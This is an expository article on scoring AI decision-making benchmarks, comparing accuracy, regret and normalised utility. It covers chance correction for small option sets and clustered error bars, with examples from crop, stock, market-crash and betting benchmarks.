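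Totals have a practical weakness because a few large outcomes can decide them. In a test of 20 independent choices between the safe box and the first risky box, a model that always picks the safe box has a 39% chance of finishing with the higher total, even though its policy is worse. Over 1,000 choices, the chance falls to about 4%.

With regret, it doesn't matter whether the evaluator subtracts before or after averaging, because the average of $m_i - u_i$ equals the average of $m_i$ minus the average of $u_i$. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) reports that Hill and Kertz analysed the prophet problem using regret decades ago. They found that when values lie between 0 and 1, the chooser can keep the expected shortfall to at most 1/4. But regret stays in the units of the problem, so large farms still dominate its average.

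To limit the influence of large farms without distorting the choice, an evaluator can divide each problem's utilities by a positive number fixed beforehand, such as the farm's acreage or the trader's budget, and then compute a ratio of totals. If a test combines different tasks, such as fruits and stocks, it makes sense to compute a ratio of totals within each task and average those ratios. Each task then counts equally, and the score within each task still reflects total utility.

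### What to state with "mean normalised utility"

The phrase "mean normalised utility" could describe either average, so a report should give the formula. It should also state the zero point, which affects both averages.

Readers also need to know what happened to problems with a zero, negative or very small denominator. Deb and Krishnan score each run of their simulated business on a scale where a simple ordering rule gets 0 and their reference program gets 1. They left out of the benchmark any run in which the rule and the program cost nearly the same, because such runs could not separate good decisions from bad ones. Leaving them out also prevents a tiny denominator from producing an enormous score, but the average then covers only the remaining runs. A ratio of totals could include the discarded runs, which would add little to either sum.

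An evaluator can easily publish both the mean of ratios and the ratio of totals, since they use the same data. If the ratio of totals is higher, the model tended to obtain a larger share of the available utility on problems where the best option was worth more. If it is lower, the model tended to obtain a smaller share on those problems, and the mean of ratios alone would overstate how much of the total available utility it obtained.

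## When do accuracy and realised utility rank models differently?

A correct pick always has a normalised utility of 1, so any gap between mean normalised utility and accuracy comes from what the wrong picks earn. Suppose a model picks the hindsight-best action in a share $p$ of the problems, and its wrong picks obtain an average share $r$ of the best option's value. The mean of ratios is then

$$\text{mean normalised utility} = p + (1-p)\,r.$$

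Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the shortfall from a perfect score:

$$1 - \text{mean normalised utility} = (1-p)(1-r).$$

This is the error rate multiplied by the average loss per error, and accuracy measures only the error rate. Regret splits the same way, into the error rate and the average regret of a wrong pick. The ratio of totals also splits this way, because its shortfall is total regret divided by the total obtainable utility.

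Two invented models show how far the scores can diverge:

| Model | Accuracy ($p$) | Average ratio on wrong picks ($r$) | Shortfall | Mean normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.975 |

Model A finds the best option more often than model B, but its errors lose ten times as much utility. If a paper reports only accuracy $p$ and the mean of ratios, a reader can still work out $r$, the mean ratio on the model's errors, by subtracting $p$ from the overall mean and dividing by $1-p$.

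### When a reversal is impossible

If model A is more accurate than model B, B can have the higher normalised utility only if

$$\frac{1-r_B}{1-r_A} < \frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}.$$

In the example, A makes 40 errors for every 50 of B's, so B has higher realised utility if its errors lose, on average, less than 80% as much utility as A's. If B's errors lose at least as much on average as A's, A ranks higher on both measures. This is always the case when every error loses the same amount, as in the earlier example of a horse bet at equal odds.

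An evaluator who knows roughly how much utility a wrong pick loses can tell from accuracy which model has the higher normalised utility, if the accuracy gap is large enough. Suppose every wrong pick loses between 10% and 30% of the best option's value. Model A's average loss per error is then at most three times model B's, so A must have the higher normalised utility if its error rate is less than a third of B's.

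The two scores can't rank two models in opposite orders on a single problem, because a correct choice never earns less utility than a wrong one. A reversal needs at least two problems, with one model making fewer errors but losing more utility in total. On DeLLMa's fruit task, the leading methods ranked in the same order on both scores.

### Experiments before a market crash

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2026) reports both the number of correct picks and the regret for models facing a simulated market crash. The simulated market has a single asset, and a large sale is about to push its price down. The model must either make a trader who bought with borrowed money sell half of their holding before the crash, or post a standing offer to buy, which supports the price during the crash.

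Either choice can be right. In some of the simulated markets, falling prices force the indebted trader to sell, which pushes prices down further. In others, the dealers who normally stand ready to trade reduce the amount they offer to buy as prices fall. Some markets have both problems and some have neither. An intervention's utility depends on how far and for how long the price stays below its pre-crash level, with trading fees deducted.

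In one condition, a model sees only a summary of the market when it is calm. In another, it can also run up to eight experiments in a laboratory copy of the market before choosing an intervention. The simulator then runs both interventions eight times on fresh random seeds. Regret is the better intervention's average utility minus that of the model's choice. It is exact for those eight runs, but another eight would give a somewhat different figure.

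The laboratory had two versions. In the adaptive laboratory, one of the simulated traders gradually shifted towards whichever of two strategies had been more profitable, as it does in the market used for scoring. In the fixed laboratory, that trader did not shift. In a placebo condition, every experiment returned the same results from an unrelated market.

Lu and colleagues fixed their main analysis before generating 24 new markets. They used each market twice, swapping the laboratory and scoring seeds, so each model had 48 decisions in each condition. Only GPT-5.6 Luna completed all of them. The last column below is Luna's total regret divided by its number of wrong picks.

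| Luna's condition | Best intervention chosen (of 48) | Mean regret | Average regret of a wrong pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 30 | 8.878 | 23.7 |
| Placebo | 33 | 6.509 | 20.8 |
| Adaptive laboratory | 37 | 3.785 | 16.5 |
| Fixed laboratory | 44 | 2.660 | 31.9 |

In the planned comparison with no experiments, access to the adaptive laboratory cut mean regret by 5.092 (95% interval 1.028 to 9.507), or 57%. Luna made 39% fewer errors with the laboratory, and its mean regret per error was 30% lower.

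The evidence that Luna became more accurate is weaker. Two planned tests on right-or-wrong outcomes gave p-values of 0.58 and 0.39, so neither met its criterion. Lu and colleagues call these tests "direction-specific", which suggests that each covered only one of the two seed arrangements, and so half of the decisions. The smaller samples may explain part of the contrast with regret.

In a fairer comparison by Lu and colleagues, Luna's regret was lower with the adaptive laboratory in 13 markets, higher in 7 and the same in 4. A sign test on the 13 and the 7, which ignores the size of each difference, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.26. Lu and colleagues ran a test that takes size into account, checking how often randomly reversing the signs of the 24 differences would produce an average at least as extreme as the observed one. Its p-value was lower, at 0.075, because the laboratory tended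 to help more in the 13 markets than it hurt in the 7. That is still borderline, and Lu and colleagues warn that the method behind their 95% interval can produce intervals that are too narrow with only 24 markets.

It is also unclear why Luna improved. Its regret was 2.724 lower with the adaptive laboratory than with the placebo, but the interval for this difference runs from a reduction of 6.263 to an increase of 0.972. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing any crash data at all.

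The study can't show whether the result extends to the other two models, Sol and Terra. An infrastructure failure blocked 91 of Sol's 192 decisions, and 110 of Terra's ended in responses that the program could not read. In the main comparison, that left 20 of 48 pairs complete for Sol and 16 of 48 for Terra. Most of Terra's failures came in the conditions with experiments, so the remaining pairs are not a random sample.

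### A reversal in the exploratory results

An earlier, exploratory study by the same researchers has complete records for four models, and its results include reversals.

| Model | Adaptive laboratory: best choices (of 48) | Adaptive laboratory: mean regret | Fixed laboratory: best choices (of 48) | Fixed laboratory: mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 0.764 | 46 | 1.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 1.575 | 44 | 3.160 |
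| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 3.550 | 41 | 4.441 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 | 4.551 | 43 | 3.287 |

Sol chose the better intervention more often with the fixed laboratory, but had lower regret with the adaptive one. Its two errors with the fixed laboratory averaged about 26 units of regret, while its six errors with the adaptive laboratory averaged about 6. Terra shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

The two scores can also rank the models differently. With the adaptive laboratory, GPT-5.5 made three errors and Sol made six, but GPT-5.5's mean regret was about twice Sol's. The scores put all four models in the same order with the fixed laboratory and with no experiments.

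These reversals come from very few decisions. Sol's mean regret was 0.327 lower with the adaptive laboratory, with an interval from 1.925 lower to 0.786 higher. Lu and colleagues had already examined these markets, and they chose how to calculate the intervals after seeing the results. The table shows that reversals occur in real results, but it does not show that Sol would do better with the adaptive laboratory in new markets.

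### Correct selection and opportunity cost

Engineers face the same choice of score when they use simulation to choose between designs for a factory or a computer network. They often simulate each design many times and pick the one with the best average, but each run has a random element, so the design they pick may not be the best. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) defines two measures of how well such a procedure works. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen design is the best, and the expected opportunity cost is the average difference in true performance between the best design and the chosen one. These correspond to accuracy and regret, except that "best" means best on average rather than best in a particular run.

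Suppose we compare two factory layouts whose daily profits each vary with a standard deviation of $100, and simulate each layout for 50 independent days. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $20. If the profits follow a normal distribution, the results depend on the true difference as follows:

| True difference in daily profit | Chance of choosing the worse layout | Expected opportunity cost |
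|---|---|---|
| $2 | 46% | $0.92 |
| $15 | 23% | $3.40 |
| $60 | 0.1% | $0.08 |

When the layouts are almost equally good, the choice is nearly random, but a wrong choice costs very little. An error would be expensive if one layout were much better, but it would almost never happen. The expected opportunity cost is at most about $3.40 for any true difference, while the chance of an error can be almost 50%.

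Procedures that guarantee a high probability of correct selection therefore usually require the user to specify the smallest difference worth detecting. Chick and Inoue (2001), in *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System*, divide the simulation runs between designs to reduce either the opportunity cost or the probability of an incorrect selection, whichever the user chooses. The two aims can require different allocations, because an extra run that distinguishes two nearly equal designs improves accuracy more than profit.

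### Accurate forecasts and valuable forecasts

Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's accuracy from its value to the people who use it, and Murphy and Ehrendorfer examined the relationship between the two in 1987. An invented example with two frost forecasts shows how the more accurate forecast can be the less valuable one. Frost occurs on 100 of 1,000 nights and costs an orchard 100 each time, unless the grower pays to protect the trees.

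| | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|
| Frosts correctly forecast | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 10 of 900 | 100 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 89% |
| Total expense if protection costs 5 a night | 6,250 | 1,950 |
| Total expense if protection costs 50 a night | 8,500 | 10,500 |

Forecast X is more accurate, but it is better only for the grower with expensive protection. The grower with cheap protection would do better to protect the trees every night, which costs 5,000, than to follow X. The grower with expensive protection would do better never to protect the trees, which costs 10,000, than to follow Y.

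A false alarm wastes the cost of protection, while a missed frost costs the loss minus what protection would have cost. These are equal when protection costs half the loss, so accuracy and total expense must then rank forecasts the same way, as they do in the last row. At any other cost of protection, accuracy gives one of the two kinds of error too much weight.

Richardson shows algebraically that the value of a yes-or-no forecast depends on two independent measures of its quality, such as the share of events it correctly predicts and the share of non-events that produce a false alarm. A single accuracy figure therefore can't determine that value.

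NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* shows that, in practice, the better forecast can depend on the user. It compares a single computer forecast with an ensemble, which combines many runs to give a probability. Users of the ensemble can act at whatever probability suits their costs. Even one day ahead, most users could get more value from the ensemble, except those whose loss was about two to five times the cost of protection.

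### Benchmarks with real odds

Betting tests are useful for comparing the two scores because every bet has both a result and a payout. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 324 Japanese horse races. Most models wrote a program that estimated each horse's chance of winning, and the study then calculated the return from betting 100 yen on the top pick in every race. The track keeps about 20% of the money staked, so a bettor needs considerable skill just to break even. The last column below gives the average payout implied by the other two.

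| Pick | Races won | Return on equal bets | Average payout per yen on a winning bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite at the final odds | 34.0% | −19.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.0% | −7.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.5% | −13.1% | 3.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 24.6% | −6.9% | 3.8 |
| Random horse | 7.1% | −26.0% | 10.4 |

Betting on the favourite won most often, but it lost more money than any of the three models because its wins paid little. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the best return of all 29 models, although it picked fewer winners than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

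A losing bet pays nothing, so $r$ is 0 and the mean of ratios would equal accuracy. The total payout can still rank the models differently, since missing a winner at long odds forfeits more than missing one at short odds. But Xie and colleagues hid the odds from the models and ranked them on the quality of their forecasts and the cost of their research. A model that names the most likely winner has therefore done the task it was given, even if a horse at longer odds would have been a better bet.

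The returns are also very noisy. In a single run of 324 races, MiMo's return would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points even if all its winning bets had paid the same amount. Xie and colleagues averaged five runs, but all five used the same races, which limits how much averaging helps. MiMo's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-6 Astra is therefore no evidence that it picks more profitable horses, and its lead of 12.5 points over the favourite could also be luck.

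*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. The models received the news and current prices and could skip any market. The return in this table is total profit divided by total money invested, with larger stakes on trades in which the model was more confident.

| Model | Accuracy | Return | Rank by accuracy | Rank by return |
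|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% | 1 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% | 5 | 4 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% | 6 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% | 7 | 7 |

The rankings agree moderately, with a correlation of 0.64. Trinity Large was wrong on most of its trades but came third on returns.

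A contract that costs 95 cents must win more than 95% of the time to make money, while one that costs 10 cents needs to win only a little over 10% of the time. A model can therefore raise its accuracy by buying contracts on events that the market already considers likely. Gemini may have done some of this. It labelled 28.5% of its trades "stable yield" (compared with 0.7% for MiMo), and those trades roughly broke even.

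MiMo's first place is less secure than its 17.6% return suggests. A few successful bets on unlikely events returned more than 1,000% each, and MiMo's average return per trade was only about 0.02 standard deviations above zero. Even with independent trades in all 5,097 available markets, that average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the prediction market Polymarket for a month, and win rate and return ranked two of them in opposite order. An early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its settled positions and lost only 0.09% of its money. Grok made just 18 trades, and both models chose their own markets, so their win rates cover different problems. The returns also include positions that the models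 sold early or still held, which the win rates leave out.

The two scores ranked the models more similarly on Kalshi, another exchange, where the models chose from the same set of markets. Over the first 34 days, the Grok 4.20 version had both the highest win rate (51.9%) and the smallest loss (4.4%), while Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest win rate (15.4%) and the largest loss (26.8%). But by the end of the 57-day test, GLM-4.7 had overtaken the Grok 4.20 version on returns.

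Training a model for accuracy can lower its returns. *The Losing Winner* describes a small language model that researchers trained to predict whether the next day's Bitcoin market would rise, fall or stay roughly level. Training made its predictions significantly more accurate but reduced its returns in simulated trading. The training reward depended only on whether each prediction was correct, not on how far the price moved.

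### Which score needs fewer problems?

To compare two models, an evaluator can take the difference between their scores on each problem and average it. If the average difference is $\delta$ and the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of independent problems needed is roughly

$$N \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

for an 80% chance of finding the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A score needs fewer problems if the gap between the models is large compared with the variation from problem to problem. (The formula doesn't apply directly to DeLLMa's fruit problems, which share one harvest.)

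If two models differ only in how often they err, accuracy never needs more problems than regret. Suppose both models' errors have an average cost of $c$ and a standard deviation of $vc$. Let the models' error rates be $e_1$ and $e_2$, and assume that their errors are independent of each other. The number of problems needed with regret, divided by the number needed with accuracy, is

$$\frac{(e_1+e_2)(1+v^2)-e_1^2-e_2^2}{(e_1+e_2)-e_1^2-e_2^2}.$$

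This equals 1 if every error loses the same amount of utility and is larger otherwise, because variation in the loss then adds only noise. Suppose the models err on 30% and 40% of problems, and 99% of errors lose 1 unit of utility while the rest lose 100. Detecting the difference between the models takes about 350 problems with accuracy and about 13,800 with regret.

Regret can distinguish two models with fewer problems than accuracy can if one model's errors also lose less value. For models A and B from the start of this section, it takes about 385 problems to show with accuracy that A picks the best option more often. If A's wrong picks always obtain 50% of the best value and B's always obtain 95%, it takes only about 16 problems to show with normalised utility that B obtains more. *CrashGym* may be a milder case, since Luna's errors became rarer and lost less value with the adaptive laboratory.

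Betting returns usually have the opposite problem, because payouts vary so much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored models on the same 1,367 events by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and by the return from betting $1 on each market. Among the five models the paper highlights, the weakest model's 95% interval for Brier score does not overlap any of the other four, but its interval for returns overlaps three of them.

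A few outcomes can decide a model's return. In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), one forecasting model made a profit of 1.4% betting on 280 matches, but it would have made a loss without the six most profitable ones. One of the least accurate models had the highest return. *KellyBench* (2026) has language models bet on a season of English football, and only 3 of its 25 runs made a profit. Because returns can vary in this way, it also judges each model's strategy against a 52-point rubric, which experts in quantitative betting helped write.

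However, scores based on money can be more sensitive. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026), forecasters bet against one another as they update their probabilities during a game. The odds come from their forecasts, and each stake depends on how much they disagree. In one example, Alice and Bob have identical average Brier scores, but Bob makes each change one step later than Alice and loses $9.45 of his $50 to her. In simulations, this method was generally better than the average Brier score at telling a correct forecasting model from an incorrect one. The method works only for forecasters who report probabilities.

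An evaluator can estimate $\sigma$ and $\delta$ for each score from a pilot test and then choose the number of problems. But a larger test will not make the scores agree if one model is truly more accurate and the other truly obtains more utility. With 385 problems, an evaluator would usually find that model A is significantly more accurate and that model B obtains significantly more utility, and both findings would be correct.

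## What do small sets of options do to the scores?

A model that picks at random finds the better of two crops half the time, but the best of seven only 14% of the time. A score therefore depends on the number of options in each problem as well as on how well the model chooses. Small sets also cause difficulty when an evaluator builds many of them from the same few options, as Liu and colleagues did for DeLLMa, because the problems then share outcomes.

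### Correcting accuracy for chance

With $n$ options and one winner, the chance level of top-choice accuracy is $1/n$. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that random picking scores 0 on average and perfect picking scores 1:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

After correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.53 with seven. *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark for language models, applies the same correction as a penalty. With $n$ options, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $1/(n-1)$ of a point, so random guessing scores zero on average.

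A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score, down to −1 with two options. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machinery, keeps these negative scores in its averages. Raising them to zero would hide worse-than-chance performance and give a guessing model a positive average, because its unlucky results would no longer offset its lucky ones.

The correction puts small and large sets on the same scale, but scores from small sets are still noisier. If a model guesses on $N$ independent problems with $n$ options each, its corrected accuracy has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N(n-1)}$. For 100 problems, that is 0.10 with two options and 0.04 with seven. It therefore takes six times as many two-option problems as seven-option problems to distinguish a given corrected score from guessing.

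The correction also assumes that a model picks at random from all the options when it doesn't have the answer. Suppose a model can rule out two of four crops because they cannot grow in the farmer's climate, but has no basis for choosing between the other two. It picks one of them at random, is right half the time, and gets a corrected score of 0.33. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) studies a similar effect in multiple-choice exams, where a model can pick the correct answer just because it is the least implausible. The paper calls the gain "elimination credit" and reduces it by pooling the options from several questions. With five questions of four options each, the model has to find each answer among 20 options, and the chance level falls from 1/4 to 1/20.

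Elimination credit is a flaw in an exam meant to test whether a model knows the answer. But ruling out bad crops is part of choosing well for a farmer, so some credit seems fair in that case. If every farmer already knows that two of the crops won't grow, it makes more sense to set the chance level at 1/2, which gives the model a score of 0.

A model without foresight may be unable to achieve a corrected score of 1. For the farmer with three crops, the highest accuracy such a model can expect is 60%, from always recommending rice, which gives a corrected score of only 0.40. Always recommending maize, the best action given the evidence, scores −0.50.

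### The chance level of normalised utility

Normalised utility often has a much higher chance level than accuracy. If two options are worth 100 and 95, a random pick scores 0.975 on average. A model that always picks the worse option still scores 0.95, so its choice can change the score by at most 0.05.

This floor tends to fall as the number of options grows, because the best of many options is usually further above the average than the best of two. If each option's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 100, a random pick averages 50 and the best of $n$ options averages $100n/(n+1)$. The ratio of these averages is 0.75 for two options and 0.57 for seven.

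DeLLMa's fruits are closer together in revenue. If each had earned the revenue shown in the models' prompts, a random pick would have earned on average 85% of the best fruit's revenue in the pairs, 80% in the sets of three and 75% in the full set of seven. The average over all 120 problems would have been 79%. The chance level of accuracy falls much further, from 50% in the pairs to 14% in the full set.

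An evaluator can also subtract the floor, the score of a random pick, from normalised utility. With two options, doing this within each problem removes all partial credit, as min-max does, because the better option always scores 1 and the worse one −1. If the evaluator adds up the problems before subtracting, the score still reflects how much the options differ in utility.

For example, suppose one problem offers 100 and 95, another offers 100 and 20, and the model picks 95 in the first and 100 in the second. Its normalised gain over a random pick averages (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. But its total is 195, while random picks would average 157.5 in total and the best picks would give 200. The model therefore captured 37.5 of the 42.5 available above random, or 88%.

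### Sets of different sizes

DeLLMa's seven options give 120 problems of six different sizes. The expected number of correct random picks is

$$\frac{21}{2} + \frac{35}{3} + \frac{35}{4} + \frac{21}{5} + \frac{7}{6} + \frac{1}{7} \approx 36.4,$$

which is 30.4% of 120. An evaluator can correct the overall accuracy using this average chance level, or correct each problem separately and then average, as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions about audiovisual art. The results differ slightly because the second method penalises a mistake on a small set more heavily. Picking the wrong option instead of the right one costs 2 points in a pair and 1.17 in a set of seven.

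In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their own decision method on DeLLMa's problems and reported the results by number of options. For comparison, they included GPT-4's zero-shot answers and the published results for DeLLMa-Pairs. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct picks.

| Options | Problems | Expected by chance | Agriculture: zero-shot | Agriculture: DeLLMa-Pairs | Stocks: zero-shot | Stocks: DeLLMa-Pairs |
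|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 35 | 11.7 | 14 | 27 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 35 | 8.8 | 6 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.2 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 120 | 36.4 | 33 | 84 | 33 | 74 |

(DeLLMa's best configuration did a little better, with 88 correct picks on Agriculture and 77 on Stocks.)

On Agriculture, the accuracy of DeLLMa-Pairs falls from 90.5% with two options to 0% with seven. On Stocks, it rises from 66.7% to 100%. Each final figure comes from a single problem, so it can only be 0% or 100%.

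The choice of average can change which task looks harder. When every problem counts equally, DeLLMa-Pairs scores 70.0% on Agriculture and 61.7% on Stocks. When every set size counts equally, it scores 53.0% on Agriculture and 71.4% on Stocks, because the one problem with seven options then gets a sixth of the weight.

Chen and colleagues observe that the simpler methods get worse as the number of options grows, while their own stays accurate. But all the sets in a task share the same outcomes, which can make scores rise or fall with the number of options even if a model's judgement of the individual options never changes. The pattern may therefore not reflect a difference in how well the methods handle complicated choices.

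### How one fruit decides 63 problems

Of the seven fruits, the one that earned the most in the following year is the right answer in every problem that includes it. It can appear with any non-empty selection of the other six, which makes $2^6 - 1 = 63$ problems, or 52.5% of the total. The second-highest earner is the right answer in the 31 problems that include it but not the first, and the third-highest in another 15. The remaining four fruits are the right answer in only 11 problems combined.

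Suppose a model has its own fixed ranking of the fruits and always picks the highest-ranked one on offer. If its ranking is perfect except that the top two fruits are swapped, it gets 32 of the 120 problems wrong and scores 88, which happens to equal DeLLMa's best result on Agriculture. If instead only the bottom two are swapped, it gets one problem wrong.

A model that ranks the true winner first gets at least 63 problems right, however poor the rest of its ranking is. Its accuracy tends to rise with the number of options, because the winner appears in 29% of the pairs, 71% of the sets of five and the only set of seven. If the model ranks another fruit first, it gets the set of seven wrong and at most two of the seven sets of six right.

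This may explain much of the difference between DeLLMa-Pairs' two trends. On Stocks, a fixed ranking with the winner first would make at least 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 correct picks in sets of two to seven. DeLLMa-Pairs made 14, 18, 22, 13, 6 and 1. The pattern is similar, although its 13 correct picks with five options are two below the minimum for such a ranking. These results could have come largely from one good judgement about one stock, but the totals can't confirm that because they don't show which problems DeLLMa-Pairs got right.

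### How far luck can move the score

To see how much luck a single harvest allows, suppose that the model's fixed ranking is pure guesswork. Take a fruit that truly beats $m$ others, and let $D_m$ be the number of those $m$ that the model also ranks below it. The fruit is the right answer whenever all the other fruits in the set are among the $m$. The model picks it only if they are all among the $D_m$ as well, which happens in $2^{D_m} - 1$ problems. Adding up over the seven fruits gives

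$$\text{number correct} = \sum_{m=0}^{6}\left(2^{D_m} - 1\right).$$

In a random ranking, $D_m$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$, and the seven values are independent. (To see why, build the ranking by inserting the fruits one at a time, starting with the worst. Each new fruit is equally likely to land in any position among those already there, wherever they are.) The average number correct is

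$$\sum_{m=0}^{6}\left(\frac{2^{m+1}-1}{m+1} - 1\right) \approx 36.4,$$

the same as for independent guesses. The variance is much larger:

$$\sum_{m=0}^{6}\left[\frac{4^{m+1}-1}{3(m+1)} - \left(\frac{2^{m+1}-1}{m+1}\right)^2\right] \approx 607.$$

This makes the standard deviation 24.6 problems, or 20.5 percentage points. A model that guessed independently on each problem would have a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The variance for a model with a fixed ranking is about 25 times as large, so its results on the 120 problems provide about as much information as results on five independent ones.

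High scores are therefore fairly common by luck. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 458 (9%) get at least 77 problems right, which was DeLLMa's best score on Stocks, and 204 (4%) get at least 88, its best score on Agriculture. If the problems were independent, even a score of 77 would be more than eight standard deviations above chance.

DeLLMa's two results are stronger evidence together than separately. If the fruit harvest and the month of trading were unrelated, an uninformed method would reach both scores about 0.4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for DeLLMa, because both scores come from its best configuration. DeLLMa's advantage over other methods is less certain than its advantage over chance. It led o1-preview by 40 points on Agriculture, but the difference between the scores of two unrelated, uninformed rankings on one harvest would have a standard deviation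 of 29 points.

Real models lie between a fixed ranking and a fresh guess on every problem. Each prompt contains only the parts of the market report relevant to its set of fruits, and DeLLMa also draws new scenarios for each problem. Both can make a model's preferences shift from one set to another. But Liu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that models often gave the same answer every time they repeated a prompt, even with more randomness in the sampling. This suggests that the models weren't choosing at random, though it doesn't prove that they kept the same preferences across different sets.

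### Why a baseline can fall below chance

With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4 picked the better fruit in 13 of the 21 pairs, slightly more than expected by chance. It got all 29 problems with five or more options wrong. Independent guesses would all be wrong only 0.2% of the time, so this looks like strong evidence that the model's reasoning fails in some way when there are many options.

A random fixed ranking gets all 29 wrong much more often. This happens whenever $D_4$, $D_5$ and $D_6$ are all 3 or less, which has a probability of

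$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{4}{6}\times\frac{4}{7} \approx 30\%.$$

Such a ranking can contain useful knowledge. Suppose the fruits are numbered from 1 (the best in hindsight) to 7 (the worst), and a model ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1, 7, 5, 6. It has separated the four best fruits from the three worst, but put the best four in reverse order. It picks the best fruit in 13 pairs, 12 sets of three, 4 sets of four and no larger set. GPT-4's counts were 13, 14 and 6, and it also got no larger set right. GPT-4 may not have had this ranking, and no fixed ranking matches its results exactly. The example shows that a model can beat chance on pairs and fail on every set of five or more, even if its judgement of the fruits doesn't get worse as the sets grow.

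A fixed ranking also fits the explanation from Liu and colleagues that the models followed the sentiment of the market report. If the report describes one fruit very favourably, a model may prefer that fruit in every set that includes it. Each fruit appears in 63 problems. If the favourite turns out to be third best overall, the model will be wrong in 48 of those 63. If it turns out to be the best, the model's accuracy across all the problems will be at least 52.5%.

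Following the report could still be worse than guessing in most years, for example if high prices tend to fall back after a good season. We can't tell from a single harvest. Over many harvests, an uninformed ranking would average the chance level, but it would score below that level about 59% of the time, because a smaller number of very high scores would pull the average up.

### Error bars for problems that share an outcome

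Whether the error bars should account for the luck of the harvest depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who claims only that DeLLMa chose the best fruit in 88 of these 120 problems can ignore other possible harvests, but one who claims that it chooses fruit well needs to allow for them, because next year's farmer will face a different harvest.

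Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Here a cluster is everything that depends on the same harvest, the same month of trading or the same simulated market. In survey research, Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho,$$

where $k$ is the number of observations in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. For the random fixed ranking, the design effect is about 25 with 120 problems in the cluster, so $\rho$ is only about 0.2. A modest correlation is enough to do great damage when a cluster is this large.

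Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of problem templates affects the variability of scores on a maths benchmark that contains many variants of each template. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

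Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. With $N$ problems, scores $s_{i,c}$ for problem $i$ in cluster $c$, and an overall average of $\bar{s}$, the formula can be written as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\right)^2}.$$

If a model does unusually well or badly on a whole cluster, the deviations within it have the same sign and add up before they are squared, so the standard error is larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. He advises evaluators to report the number of clusters as well as the number of questions.

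In another method, the cluster bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the score each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the error bar. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this for 154 test instances built from 24 source tables, and *CrashGym* likewise resamples whole simulated markets. Software such as *evalci* (2026) automates the procedure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) provides a statistical model for comparing more than two language models together on clustered questions.

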